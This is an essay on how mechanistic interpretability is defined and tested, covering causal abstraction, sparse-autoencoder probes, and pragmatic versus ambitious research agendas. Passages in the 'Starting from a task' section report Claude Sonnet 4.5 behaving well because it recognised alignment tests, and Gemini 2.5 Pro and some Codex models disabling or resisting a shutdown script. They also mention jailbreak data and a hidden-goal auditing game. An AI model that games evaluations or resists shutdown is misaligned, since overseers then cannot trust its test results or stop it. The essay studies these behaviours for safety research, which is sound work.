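In *Thinking About Mechanisms* (2000), Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver gave a much-cited definition of mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from starting conditions to finishing conditions. One of their examples is how a nerve cell signals to its neighbour. The first cell releases molecules, which diffuse across a narrow gap and act on the second cell. The cells and molecules are entities, and releasing and diffusing are activities. The signal gets across because these parts are in the right places and act in the right order.

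Marcin Rabiza applies this definition to neural networks in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI). In an image classifier, the entities include neurons, filters and circuits. The activities are the operations on them, such as sliding a filter across the image. The process starts with an image and a set of weights and finishes with a probability for each class.

Rabiza describes three strategies that scientists use to discover mechanisms. They break a system into parts or subtasks, work out which part does which job, and sometimes rebuild the system to check their account. His best example is the study of curve detectors in InceptionV1. The researchers grouped the neurons in the first five convolutional layers into families and traced how simple edge filters feed into lines and then curves. They also rebuilt the detectors by hand.

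Rabiza also includes work by Bricken and colleagues, who used sparse autoencoders to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, although a list of features doesn't show much about how they interact. He thinks even saliency maps help researchers find the parts of a mechanism, though they may not be complete mechanistic explanations by themselves.

Rabiza defends incomplete explanations using the idea of a "mechanism sketch", borrowed from the philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver. A sketch is a description of a mechanism with some structural details deliberately left out. This seems to be just what a defender of the two-head explanation of induction needs.

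But Rabiza uses sketches to answer a different objection, which is that networks are abstract computations, so explaining them in terms of layers and features leaves out the physical machine that runs them. He replies that explanations of an AI system's decisions rarely need hardware details, except when something like processing speed matters. The induction-head explanation, however, leaves out steps in the computation itself, so its defenders need a separate argument that those steps don't matter to their question.

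Rabiza also reports that Craver set a much stricter standard in 2007, under which a full mechanistic explanation includes every causally relevant part and operation, without gaps or placeholders. The two ideas are compatible if a sketch is a stage toward a full explanation. A researcher could then be doing mechanistic work without yet having a mechanistic explanation, and some of the dispute about the label may come from treating the work and the explanation as the same thing.

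Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, use the philosophers' account to explain what makes the field "mechanistic". They explicitly include earlier and parallel work from NLP and computer vision, and so reject the narrow cultural sense. They also give two reasons to relax the technical boundary.

One argument is that behaviour is evidence about mechanisms. If a network that multiplies small numbers has memorised the times table instead of adding repeatedly, it should fail abruptly on numbers outside the table, and a researcher can check that without looking inside the network. Williams and colleagues add that even researchers who look inside learn what a component is for by seeing how it affects the output.

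Their other reason is that mechanisms come in levels. One neuroscientist may treat the firing of a nerve cell as a step in a larger process, while another may explain the same firing by channels opening and closing in the cell's membrane. Neither explanation is more mechanistic than the other. Williams and colleagues therefore reject the search for one true way to divide up a network. They would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and that can depend on the researcher's goal.

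This conflicts with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's idea of a single ideal explanation, though perhaps less than it seems, because one learned procedure can have accurate descriptions at several levels. The conflict arises when two explanations at the same level contradict each other, as in the two accounts of how one network does its algorithmic task. Williams and colleagues could let researchers keep both as tools if each was useful for something, but the two still couldn't both be true as causal claims.

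The philosophers' account is also narrower than the broad technical definition. Williams and colleagues require causal mechanisms, not just descriptions of regularities, so they would not count the linguist's probe as mechanistic until she intervened. Their account supports flexibility about who did the work, at what level and how completely, but it gives much less support to calling every inspection of a network mechanistic.

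Interpretability researchers also cannot import an agreed definition of "mechanism" from philosophy. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* records that definitions multiplied within about a decade of the first one, in 1996, each with its own commitments. Interpretability researchers do "not yet share a formal definition" of a mechanistic description either, according to Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They say many researchers instead assume informally that activations store the variables of a computation, that circuits transform and combine these variables, and that the circuits carry out algorithms people can understand to some degree. They also list a formal definition of "feature" among the field's open problems, and without one it is hard to define mechanisms made of features.

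### Starting from a task

Simon and colleagues also note that the field has recently split into an ambitious camp, which wants a full explanatory theory, and a pragmatic camp, which mostly wants interventions that work in particular cases. The main statement of the pragmatic position is Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda and his team published in December 2025. The team had once aimed to reverse engineer networks completely, but was disappointed by its own and others' progress. Sparse autoencoders still left out part of every activation. When researchers removed one component of a network, others compensated, which made the results of interventions hard to interpret. Meanwhile, the behaviours that most worried the team had come to involve long chains of thought and tool use.

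The team now starts from a goal that matters for safety, such as stopping models from behaving differently when someone is testing them. The models that matter most don't exist yet, so the researchers choose a "proxy task", something they can measure on a current model that should track progress towards the goal. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought, training a probe or adding a steering vector, and use more complicated methods only if these fail. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but the team suggests that after a set time, ideally about two weeks, they should look for a task that confirms they have found something.

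Their main example comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of investment.

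In another example, researchers didn't look at the model's internals. Google DeepMind's researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and warned it that it would be shut down partway through. The model could disable the shutdown script and sometimes did, even after they explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and comply. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt, so confusion may not explain every case.

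The team says there is no consensus on what mechanistic interpretability is, and offers a simple definition. Work is "mechanistic" if it uses a model's weights or activations, and it is "interpretability" if it aims to understand or explain behaviour. These two criteria give four kinds of work.

| | To understand or explain behaviour | For another purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the model's internals | Mechanistic interpretability, such as patching activations to explain an answer | "Model internals", such as steering a model or monitoring it with a probe |
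| Doesn't use them | Black-box interpretability, such as reading a chain of thought | Standard machine learning |

Nanda's team used to work only in the top left cell. It now works on anything that is either mechanistic or interpretability, which leaves out only standard machine learning. The same probe can fall in either of the top cells, depending on whether someone uses it to explain the model or only to raise an alarm.

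The pragmatists do draw a line, since they say explicitly that their programme as a whole isn't mechanistic interpretability and classify the Sonnet steering project as a use of internals for control. They object to using that line to choose what researchers work on. Someone could accept that objection and still want a strict definition for describing results.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

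The team changed direction largely because of its own results with sparse autoencoders. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with those an autoencoder finds, so researchers had judged autoencoders mainly by how accurately they reconstruct activations while keeping few features active. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, all from the DeepMind team, tried a test that anyone could understand without knowing about features. They asked which kind of probe best detects that a user is asking for something harmful.

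Smith and colleagues trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, which are tricks to stop a model from refusing. Some of the harmless ones only looked harmful, for example by asking how many words there were in a harmful request. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that weren't in the training data. They expected a probe limited to a few autoencoder features to do well on this test, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

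The score was the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A linear probe on the activations scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features fit it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap between single features and the linear probe.

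Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the autoencoders' reconstructions of the activations. These probes scored 0.0018 lower than probes on the original activations when tested on familiar prompts, and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. With an autoencoder further trained on chat data, the gaps were 0.0024 and 0.039. The reconstructions had evidently lost information that helps probes on unfamiliar prompts.

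Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, asked a similar question about 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, they chose the best of five ordinary kinds of probe by validation score, then tested whether adding autoencoder probes to the options improved test scores. An autoencoder probe had the best validation score on 14 of the tasks, but adding these probes slightly lowered average test performance. Autoencoder probes also gave no overall advantage with little data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels.

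Kantamneni and colleagues also changed the inputs in eight tasks, for instance by translating them, and found that autoencoder probes often performed worse than ordinary ones. In one task, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room", but one of the eight features it used was for objects related to scientific experiments. When they kept only the most relevant feature, the probe's score on the changed inputs rose by 0.024. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same research, they conclude that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about. Nanda worked on both studies, so they aren't fully independent, but they used different data and reached similar results.

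These results support the pragmatists' complaint that researchers had spent a long time improving a metric without knowing how useful the improvements were. They are weaker evidence about whether autoencoders help to explain a model. The linear probe was better at detecting harmful requests, but it doesn't explain why the model refuses them or fails to. Smith and colleagues suggest that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of concepts that the model itself uses. If so, even an autoencoder that found all the model's real concepts could do worse than the probe on this task. The information lost in the autoencoders' reconstructions is more worrying, because an explanation based on those reconstructions would omit it too.

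The autoencoders did help in one way. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to detect question marks, and found that only the harmless data contained questions. They fixed this and other accidental differences, which also helped the linear probe and made the comparison a little unfair to autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues could find such problems with ordinary probes too. The DeepMind team made autoencoder research a lower priority but kept the method for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

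### The case for aiming at full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by making it print messages, which each reveal a little and can mislead the programmer. A proper debugger shows the program's state and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks this difference matters most when competing hypotheses predict the same behaviour, as when a model may be hiding its real goals.

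Gao's other reason is that future systems will probably differ from current ones. A developer who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of knowing when it will stop working. He expects many pragmatic methods to fail at some point, and developers without that understanding could be caught by surprise.

Gao agrees with the pragmatists that a field needs feedback, but he thinks ambitious work can get it without safety tasks. For example, researchers can write an explanation of when a feature activates, use it to predict the activations, and replace the real activations in the model with the predictions. If the explanation is good, the model should still perform well. Gao says the strictest measures he and his colleagues can think of give every current technique a score of exactly zero, so researchers have to start with weaker measures and gradually move to stricter ones.

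He also points to progress in explaining behaviours with smaller circuits. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and didn't try to explain the MLPs. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but they did this by training new models to have simple circuits. He guesses that the approach will extend to existing models. Until someone shows this, the comparison makes the new method look better than it is.

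Google DeepMind's team would still judge ambitious work by how much it helps on tasks. Autoencoders give a reason to agree, since better reconstruction didn't lead to better probes. But Gao's tests are harder to pass, because they check whether an explanation can replace part of the model. An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without anyone understanding its features.

The first commenter on Gao's post doubted that anyone could fully understand a large model, because models absorb so much detail about the world. To answer even one question perfectly, researchers would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that makes the answer wrong. The commenter asked why work that settles for good but incomplete arguments should be called ambitious rather than pragmatic. This is a fair question about full understanding, but it doesn't address Gao's claim that a more complete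 explanation is likely to keep working for longer.

People also disagree about how discoveries happen. A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, especially before they had the theories. Another replied that most progress comes from more modest steps. Nanda's team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks that too many already do. Neither side has much evidence about what share of a field's effort should go to curiosity-driven work.

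### Can task scores crowd out understanding?

A 2026 objection to the pragmatic programme is that it aims for both higher scores and an understanding of how models work, but will in practice reward only higher scores. A method can achieve either one without the other. Research on internals also takes more resources than writing a better prompt, yet it counts as a success only if it outperforms the prompt. If projects are continued based on their scores, researchers will gradually drop the ones that produce only understanding.

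Suppose one language model were used to describe another's activations in English. This tool might be good at flagging dangerous behaviour even if nobody could tell which part of an activation led to a description, or whether the description mentioned something that wasn't there. It would then score well on the task while explaining very little.

The Sonnet audit shows why this can matter even to someone who cares only about the score. The DeepMind team says the steering worked even though the researchers had a highly incomplete understanding of what was happening in the model. But it also notes that the steering vector might have contained concepts related to misalignment. In that case the steering itself caused some of the 8%, and the model would have behaved better without it. The team doesn't think this happened, but ruling it out would require knowing more about what the vector does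 inside the model.

The DeepMind team answers the general objection by saying that researchers can choose tasks that test understanding. They can predict the effect of an intervention and then check it, as with the direction in the residual stream that controls refusal. Or they can play an auditing game like one that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran, in which they gave a model a hidden goal and other researchers had to discover it. However, the players had data that included some of the documents used to train in the goal, and the DeepMind team acknowledges that some of the winning solutions amounted to a sophisticated search through that data. Judging whether the players had understood the model would therefore require looking at how they found the goal.

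## Is a causal explanation of a network already a mechanistic one?

Three researchers could each find a cause of the chatbot's refusal to explain how to pick a lock, but make different claims. The first changes "lock" to "melon" and gets an answer, so she knows that changing the input changes the output. The second suppresses the "harmful" direction and also gets an answer, so she knows that a part of the network matters. The third traces the circuit from the word "lock" to "Sorry", so she knows how several parts are organised to produce the refusal.

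Definitions of mechanistic interpretability treat these claims differently.

| Definition | A change in the input changes the output | An internal part matters | The parts are organised to produce the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: uses weights or activations to understand behaviour | No | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow technical sense: finds causal mechanisms in internal representations | No | Yes, as a partial account | Yes |
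| Machamer, Darden and Craver: organised entities and activities | No | Not by itself | Yes |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi: a causal chain without unexplained gaps | No | No | Yes, if the chain has no gaps |
| End-to-end: a complete pathway from input to output | No | No | Only if the account covers the whole route |

The first claim isn't mechanistic under any of these definitions, though Williams and colleagues would use it as evidence about a mechanism. The second is mechanistic under some of them but not others. Saphra and Wiegreffe take "causal mechanism" from causal modelling, where it means any lawlike function from causes to effects. The claim that refusal decreases as this direction is reduced describes such a function. For Machamer, Darden and Craver, a mechanism has several parts that do different things, so one direction can't be a mechanism.

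Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) also use refusal as their running example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, and they explain what the second researcher may conclude. She can say that intervening at this place changes refusal under the conditions she tested, but she can't yet say that she has found the refusal mechanism or that her result will hold for new jailbreaks.

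### Relevance, role and organisation

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a component's causal relevance from its causal role. A component is causally relevant to a behaviour if changing the component changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs.

Researchers often test whether a component is relevant by removing it, which is called ablation. The results can mislead because the measured effect also depends on how the rest of the network responds to the removal. Suppose an attention head adds 3 points to a model's score for "Paris". When a researcher removes the head, later components receive a different input and add 2 more points, so the score falls by only 1. If they had added 3 more, the score would not have changed, and the researcher might have concluded that the head did nothing. Hu and colleagues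 cite 2024 experiments by Rushing and Nanda in which later components partly compensated for missing heads, by amounts that varied across inputs.

Removing a part can also make it look more important than it is. When neuroscientists suddenly silence one song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing immediately gets worse. The singing also gets worse if they destroy the region permanently, but it later recovers. Sudden silencing disturbs circuits further along, so the effect on singing doesn't come only from losing what the region itself does.

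To identify a component's role, a researcher has to propose what operation it performs and work out what else that predicts. For example, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". If a head carries the name of the city, pasting in its output from the sentence about the Colosseum should make "Rome" more likely. If the head only signals that a place name comes next, the same swap should change little, because both sentences end in a place name. Removing the head might lower the score for "Paris" in either case, so ablation alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

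Another question is organisation, or how the roles depend on each other. Hu and colleagues give the example of experiments on mice that had to remember which movement to make after a delay. Neurons in both halves of the brain were active during the delay. When the experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity was disrupted but soon returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both halves, the activity hadn't recovered by the end of the delay. Together, the results suggest that either half can hold the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing one half alone could not have shown.

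### How causal abstraction works

Causal abstraction lets researchers test claims about role and organisation together. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. A neural network is already a causal model, with a variable for every neuron. Researchers know all its rules, but this doesn't help much because there are too many for anyone to follow. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) therefore asks when a much smaller causal model that people can follow is a faithful simplification of the large one.

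Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, turned the idea into a procedure. The researcher writes down a small causal model, matches its variables to places in the network, and tests the match by intervening on both. Their illustration is a network that adds three digits, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then the third:

S = a + b

output = S + c

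Suppose the researcher suspects that a group of neurons, L, holds S. She uses activation patching to copy L's activations from a run on a "source" input into a run on a "base" input. This swap is called an interchange intervention, and the small model predicts its result.

Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3), which normally gives 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6). In the source run, S is 4 + 5 = 9. With S set to 9 and c still at 3, the small model gives 9 + 3 = 12. If the network also outputs 12, it matches the prediction. An output of 6 would suggest that L has no effect on the answer, and 15 would suggest that L carries the sum of all three source digits.

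A single match is weak evidence, and this one is especially weak because every digit in the source is 3 higher than its counterpart in the base, so replacing any two of them gives 12. For example, if the network added b and c first and L held that sum, the swap would give 1 + 11 = 12. A source of (7, 5, 4) separates the possibilities because the swap would give 15 under the original hypothesis, 10 if the network adds b and c first, and 13 if it adds a and c first.

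Researchers therefore try many swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = swaps where the network's output equals the small model's output ÷ all swaps tested

With three digits from 0 to 9 there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million pairs of base and source. If the researcher samples 1,000 pairs and the network matches on 950, the IIA is 95%. If it matches on every possible pair, and the place matched to c passes the same test, the small model is an exact abstraction of the network. In general terms, with N for the network and H for the small model, the requirement is

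τ(result of N under i) = result of H under ω(i)

for every intervention i in the chosen set. Here ω finds the intervention on H that corresponds to i, and τ translates the network's state into values of the small model's variables. In other words, it makes no difference whether the researcher intervenes on the network and then translates the result, or translates the intervention and then runs the small model.

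The score depends on which swaps the researcher samples. In the addition example, about 7% of random pairs have the same value of S in the base and the source. The predicted output for those pairs is the ordinary answer, so the network would match it even if it never used L. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, argues that a score means little unless researchers report how they drew the inputs and the interventions. By his simplest formula, estimating the true score to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 swaps, and the researcher must fix that number before seeing the results. Asiaee also distinguishes IIA from the "recovery" scores common in activation patching. A recovery score measures how much of a behaviour returns when the researcher restores a component, and it doesn't test any simpler model.

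A network can have a perfect IIA without adding a and b at L. Suppose it carries the two digits forward side by side and adds all three digits later. Pasting in L from the source still gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, and every other swap matches too. The small model is still a correct abstraction, because τ can take the two digits at L and add them. But then τ does the addition, and the researcher would be wrong to report that the network has already added a and b at L. She could check by comparing inputs that begin 4, 5 with inputs that begin 3, 6. If L holds only the sum, its activations should be much the same for both.

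Geiger and colleagues also used the method on a harder task, in which a model reads two sentences full of words like "every", "no" and "not" and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A model based on BERT, an early transformer, got 88% right on the hardest test, while an older recurrent design got 46%. The small causal model was an algorithm that compared the two sentences phrase by phrase and combined the results in a tree. The BERT model partly matched this algorithm under interchange interventions, and the recurrent model showed no such structure. This is some evidence that the BERT model did well because it had learned something like the algorithm.

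### The case for defining "mechanistic" this way

Causal abstraction is a good candidate for what "mechanistic" should mean. It rules out explanations that fit the outputs but have nothing to do with the network's workings, since a wrong intermediate step will usually produce a wrong prediction under some swap. It also requires stronger evidence than a probe or a saliency score, neither of which would show that the network uses L as the sum of a and b.

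The approach also helps with the demand that an explanation leave no unexplained gaps. Nobody can list every step in a useful explanation, and Saphra and Wiegreffe note that people normally cope by naming only the cause closest to the outcome. Researchers who can intervene anywhere in a network have another option. They can leave out any detail as long as the small model still predicts what happens when they intervene on the variables it keeps. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues also define approximate abstraction, which lets researchers give partial credit to explanations that are only roughly right. They describe activation patching, circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and steering in the same terms, so that researchers can compare what different methods have shown.

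But the same paper also describes purely behavioural methods as causal abstractions, with just two variables, an input and an output. It describes measuring how much of an effect passes through one component as a causal abstraction with a chain of three variables. All three researchers who studied the refusal could therefore state their results as causal abstractions, including the one who never looked inside the chatbot, so being a causal abstraction isn't enough to make an explanation mechanistic. Someone defending the view that it is enough would have to add that the small model needs internal variables, and enough of them to show how the behaviour comes about. That is a sensible addition, but people can disagree about how many are enough.

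### When the mapping is too flexible

The addition example assumed that S is stored in its own group of neurons. Real networks tend to spread information across many neurons that also encode other information. So researchers convert the activations to new coordinates with a reversible function, swap one or more of the new coordinates, and convert back. In distributed alignment search, the standard method, they train this function so that the swaps give the outputs the small model predicts. The function is usually a rotation of activation space, so a variable can lie along any direction.

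Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the function can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, under a few assumptions. The most important are that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, that for each possible output, every layer has some activations that would produce it, and that the network is big enough to fit the algorithm. The proof covers only swaps that use values from actual inputs, the kind researchers normally make.

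This works, roughly, because a flexible enough function can identify the base and the source from their activations, provided every input produces unique activations. The function can then be built so that each swap produces activations that give the answer the algorithm requires, so success depends little on the network.

Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such functions. In one task, the input is four objects, each a list of four numbers, and the network must determine whether the first two are the same, whether the last two are the same, and whether those two answers agree. Their three-layer network solved this almost perfectly. With linear mappings, the algorithm that checks both pairs and then compares the results fitted the early layers well and the third layer much worse. Researchers would normally infer from this where the network stores each variable. But with a non-linear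 mapping the algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly, which no longer supported that inference. The most complex mapping also reached over 80% IIA on a network with random weights. One algorithm stayed at about 50% with every mapping, apparently because the mappings they trained weren't powerful enough.

Their second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given a prompt such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks which of two orders the names come in and picks the answer accordingly. Only the two larger models learned the task, but the non-linear mappings reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised models of every size. The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, so the problem is broader in practice than the proof shows.

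One reply is to restrict the mapping. Linear mappings distinguished trained models from untrained ones much better. In the largest Pythia model, they came close to a perfect match only at the end of training, and their score rose roughly as the model's own ability did. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to think the model represents the variable linearly, but that they can't justify the inference formally. They advise researchers to use linear mappings where they have reason to expect linear representations. But researchers often use these methods to find out how a network represents something, and the restriction assumes part of the answer. Earlier work on probes had the same problem, since a powerful probe can learn a task by itself, and researchers never agreed on how powerful a probe should be.

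Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a different reply. They accept the theorem and compare it to old arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation. They grant that a network implements an algorithm even when the mapping is bizarre, because the mapping gives control over the network's outputs, but they deny that every such implementation is explanatory. In their view, a good explanation should also help predict the network's behavior on untested inputs, and this requires the algorithm's variables to correspond to something "native" to how the network works.

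Their example is a child who can tell whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. If she really checks each pair and then compares the results, she should still succeed when a pair of arrows replaces a pair of faces. Sutter and colleagues' data fit this reply. Their non-linear mapping did well on new sentences about mangoes only when the names had appeared in training, and did badly otherwise. So testing on unfamiliar inputs can expose some empty explanations. But anyone who gives this reply concedes the main point, because such testing is a requirement that causal abstraction doesn't contain.

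### Parasite features

Restricting the mapping to linear functions doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear mapping can join two unrelated directions in a network and make them look like a single feature. The paper starts with the absurd hypothesis that a language model uses the subject's gender to choose between a singular and a plural verb, as in "The man next to the counter is" and "The woman next to the counter are".

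This could pass the test if, for example, a normal English model had one extra neuron that recorded gender and connected to nothing. Suppose this neuron is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". A separate direction controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are", and both sentences have −0.5 there. The swap is made along a diagonal that combines the neuron and the verb direction equally. Going from "man" to "woman" is a change of 2 on the gender neuron, but the swap adds 1 to the neuron and 1 to the verb direction, which rises from −0.5 to +0.5. The model now prefers "are", so gender appears to control the verb even though the gender neuron has no effect on anything.

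Sutter and colleagues found mappings of this kind in Pythia-1b, an ordinary model with no neuron added, using a rotation followed by a linear function of just two coordinates. Nobody would believe the result, so it does no harm in itself. Their other case is a hypothesis that researchers had seriously proposed in a published benchmark. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a 1 from the ones column to the tens, and language models might do the same. If so, replacing the carry in "27 + 64" with the carry of 0 from "18 + 11" should change the answer from 91 to 81.

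In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers had failed to find such a variable with rotations, but with the slightly more flexible mapping they found one that controlled the answer well. When they deleted the two dimensions it used, the model's accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. So the dimensions were enough to change the answer, but the model hardly seemed to depend on them. Sutter and colleagues admit that self-repair could also explain such a small drop, but two other findings make a parasite more likely. First, the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that moved the answer, whereas the corresponding directions overlapped when the researchers studied real agreement between subject and verb. Second, the same carry signal could also shift the answer by amounts other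 than 10, which would be odd if it were part of carrying.

Stricter limits on the mapping might help. *Parasite Features* depends partly on mappings that can amplify a small difference until it changes the output, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that can't amplify their input. However, Sutter and colleagues also prove a version of their result for rotations, which don't amplify anything, under stricter assumptions about the network. They conclude that matching the algorithm's behaviour under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be faithful.

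### Many explanations of one small network

The problems so far come from the mapping. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found a related problem with much simpler mappings. They trained networks small enough to search exhaustively, so they could count the explanations that passed the field's usual tests.

Their first network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first" and accept either. A mechanistic explanation should specify which steps the network uses and where.

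The researchers first looked for circuits. They found 85 parts of the network that computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. Each part had, on average, about 536 consistent readings as a set of logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. They then worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that matched their variables. They found 159 mappings with a perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

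As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping that passed, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. Training a network to do several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

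These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But a network might really do the same job in two places, and self-repair suggests that large models have some redundancy of this kind. Also, a circuit that works when a researcher removes everything else may not be the one the whole network relies on. A more serious finding is that two different algorithms both had a perfect IIA in the same network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would expect further work on the internals to show which of two conflicting explanations is right. Here the researchers had already tried every mapping of the kind they allowed, and IIA, the standard score, still didn't distinguish the two algorithms.

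*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points to one reason why a causal explanation of a network may not be a mechanistic one. Even if two models agree under all corresponding interventions, that agreement may not show where the larger model represents each variable. Researchers need a separate claim about location, and different claims may fit equally well.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses. A pragmatist may accept many explanations if each one predicts the network's behaviour and helps to control it. Physicists likewise use two standard formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Someone who wants one explanation could prefer the simplest, but in these experiments simplicity didn't narrow the candidates to one, and it would be strange to reject an explanation because it used one more neuron than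 another. A stricter option is to require evidence that the parts of the network an explanation leaves out don't matter to the behaviour. That would rule out many circuits that work only in isolation.

Joshi and colleagues suggest that researchers report the whole set of explanations that their evidence can't tell apart, and claim only what those explanations have in common. This might be very little for the XOR network. Nobody can list the whole set for a large model, but a researcher can still name the rivals she has tested and the ones she hasn't. Large models trained on varied data may have fewer rival explanations than these toy networks, and the results on several tasks are weak evidence that they do. Méloux and colleagues reply that someone has to demonstrate this, and nobody can run their exhaustive search on a language model.

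### Necessary but not sufficient

If "mechanistic" means more than looking inside a network, a mechanistic explanation needs causal evidence. A claim about how parts produce a behaviour is causal, and a correlation between activations and outputs can't establish it. The evidence can come from reading the network's weights instead of from ablation or swapping, because the weights determine how each neuron depends on earlier ones. Olah and colleagues worked out how a network detects curves this way. A component can also belong to the mechanism even if removing it doesn't change the output, because other components may compensate for the loss (self-repair).

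Causal evidence isn't enough to make an explanation mechanistic. Ablation can show that a component is relevant without showing its role. High interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is much better evidence, because it tests particular roles in a particular arrangement, but an algorithm can score 100% on a network that has learned nothing. As checks, a researcher can decide before she starts how flexible the mapping from algorithm to network may be, and run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. She can also test the mapping on inputs unlike those she used to find it, and see whether the network still works normally without the dimensions the mapping picks out.

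Rival algorithms need their own tests, preferably on swaps where they predict different answers, as with the source (7, 5, 4). Hu and colleagues would also look for what stays the same across models. They cite evidence that a circuit's algorithm can remain fairly stable over training and across model sizes, even when different heads come to implement it. An explanation of that algorithm would have more support than one tied to the heads of a single model.

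By these standards, the researcher who suppressed the "harmful" direction has causal evidence that could be part of a mechanistic explanation of the refusal, but she doesn't yet have the explanation. She would still need to find out what the direction does and how the parts of the network before and after it depend on one another.

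## Does explaining a network through human concepts count as mechanistic?

The researcher who suppressed the chatbot's "harmful" direction started from her own concept without asking which concepts the chatbot uses. All concept-based interpretability starts this way, and researchers disagree about whether its results can be mechanistic.

### Concept activation vectors

The best-known concept-based method comes from image classification. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) used it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* to measure, for example, how much stripes matter when a trained network recognises a zebra. The researcher defines "striped" with a set of photos of striped things and a set of random photos. She runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of the two sets. The classifier's boundary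 is a flat surface in activation space, and the concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to it, pointing towards the striped photos.

She then works out how the network's score for "zebra" would respond to a small step in that direction. Let a be the activations that a photo produces at this layer, h(a) the zebra score that the rest of the network computes from them, and v the CAV, scaled to length 1. The photo's sensitivity to stripes is the directional derivative

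S = lim (h(a + εv) − h(a)) / ε = ∇h(a) · v

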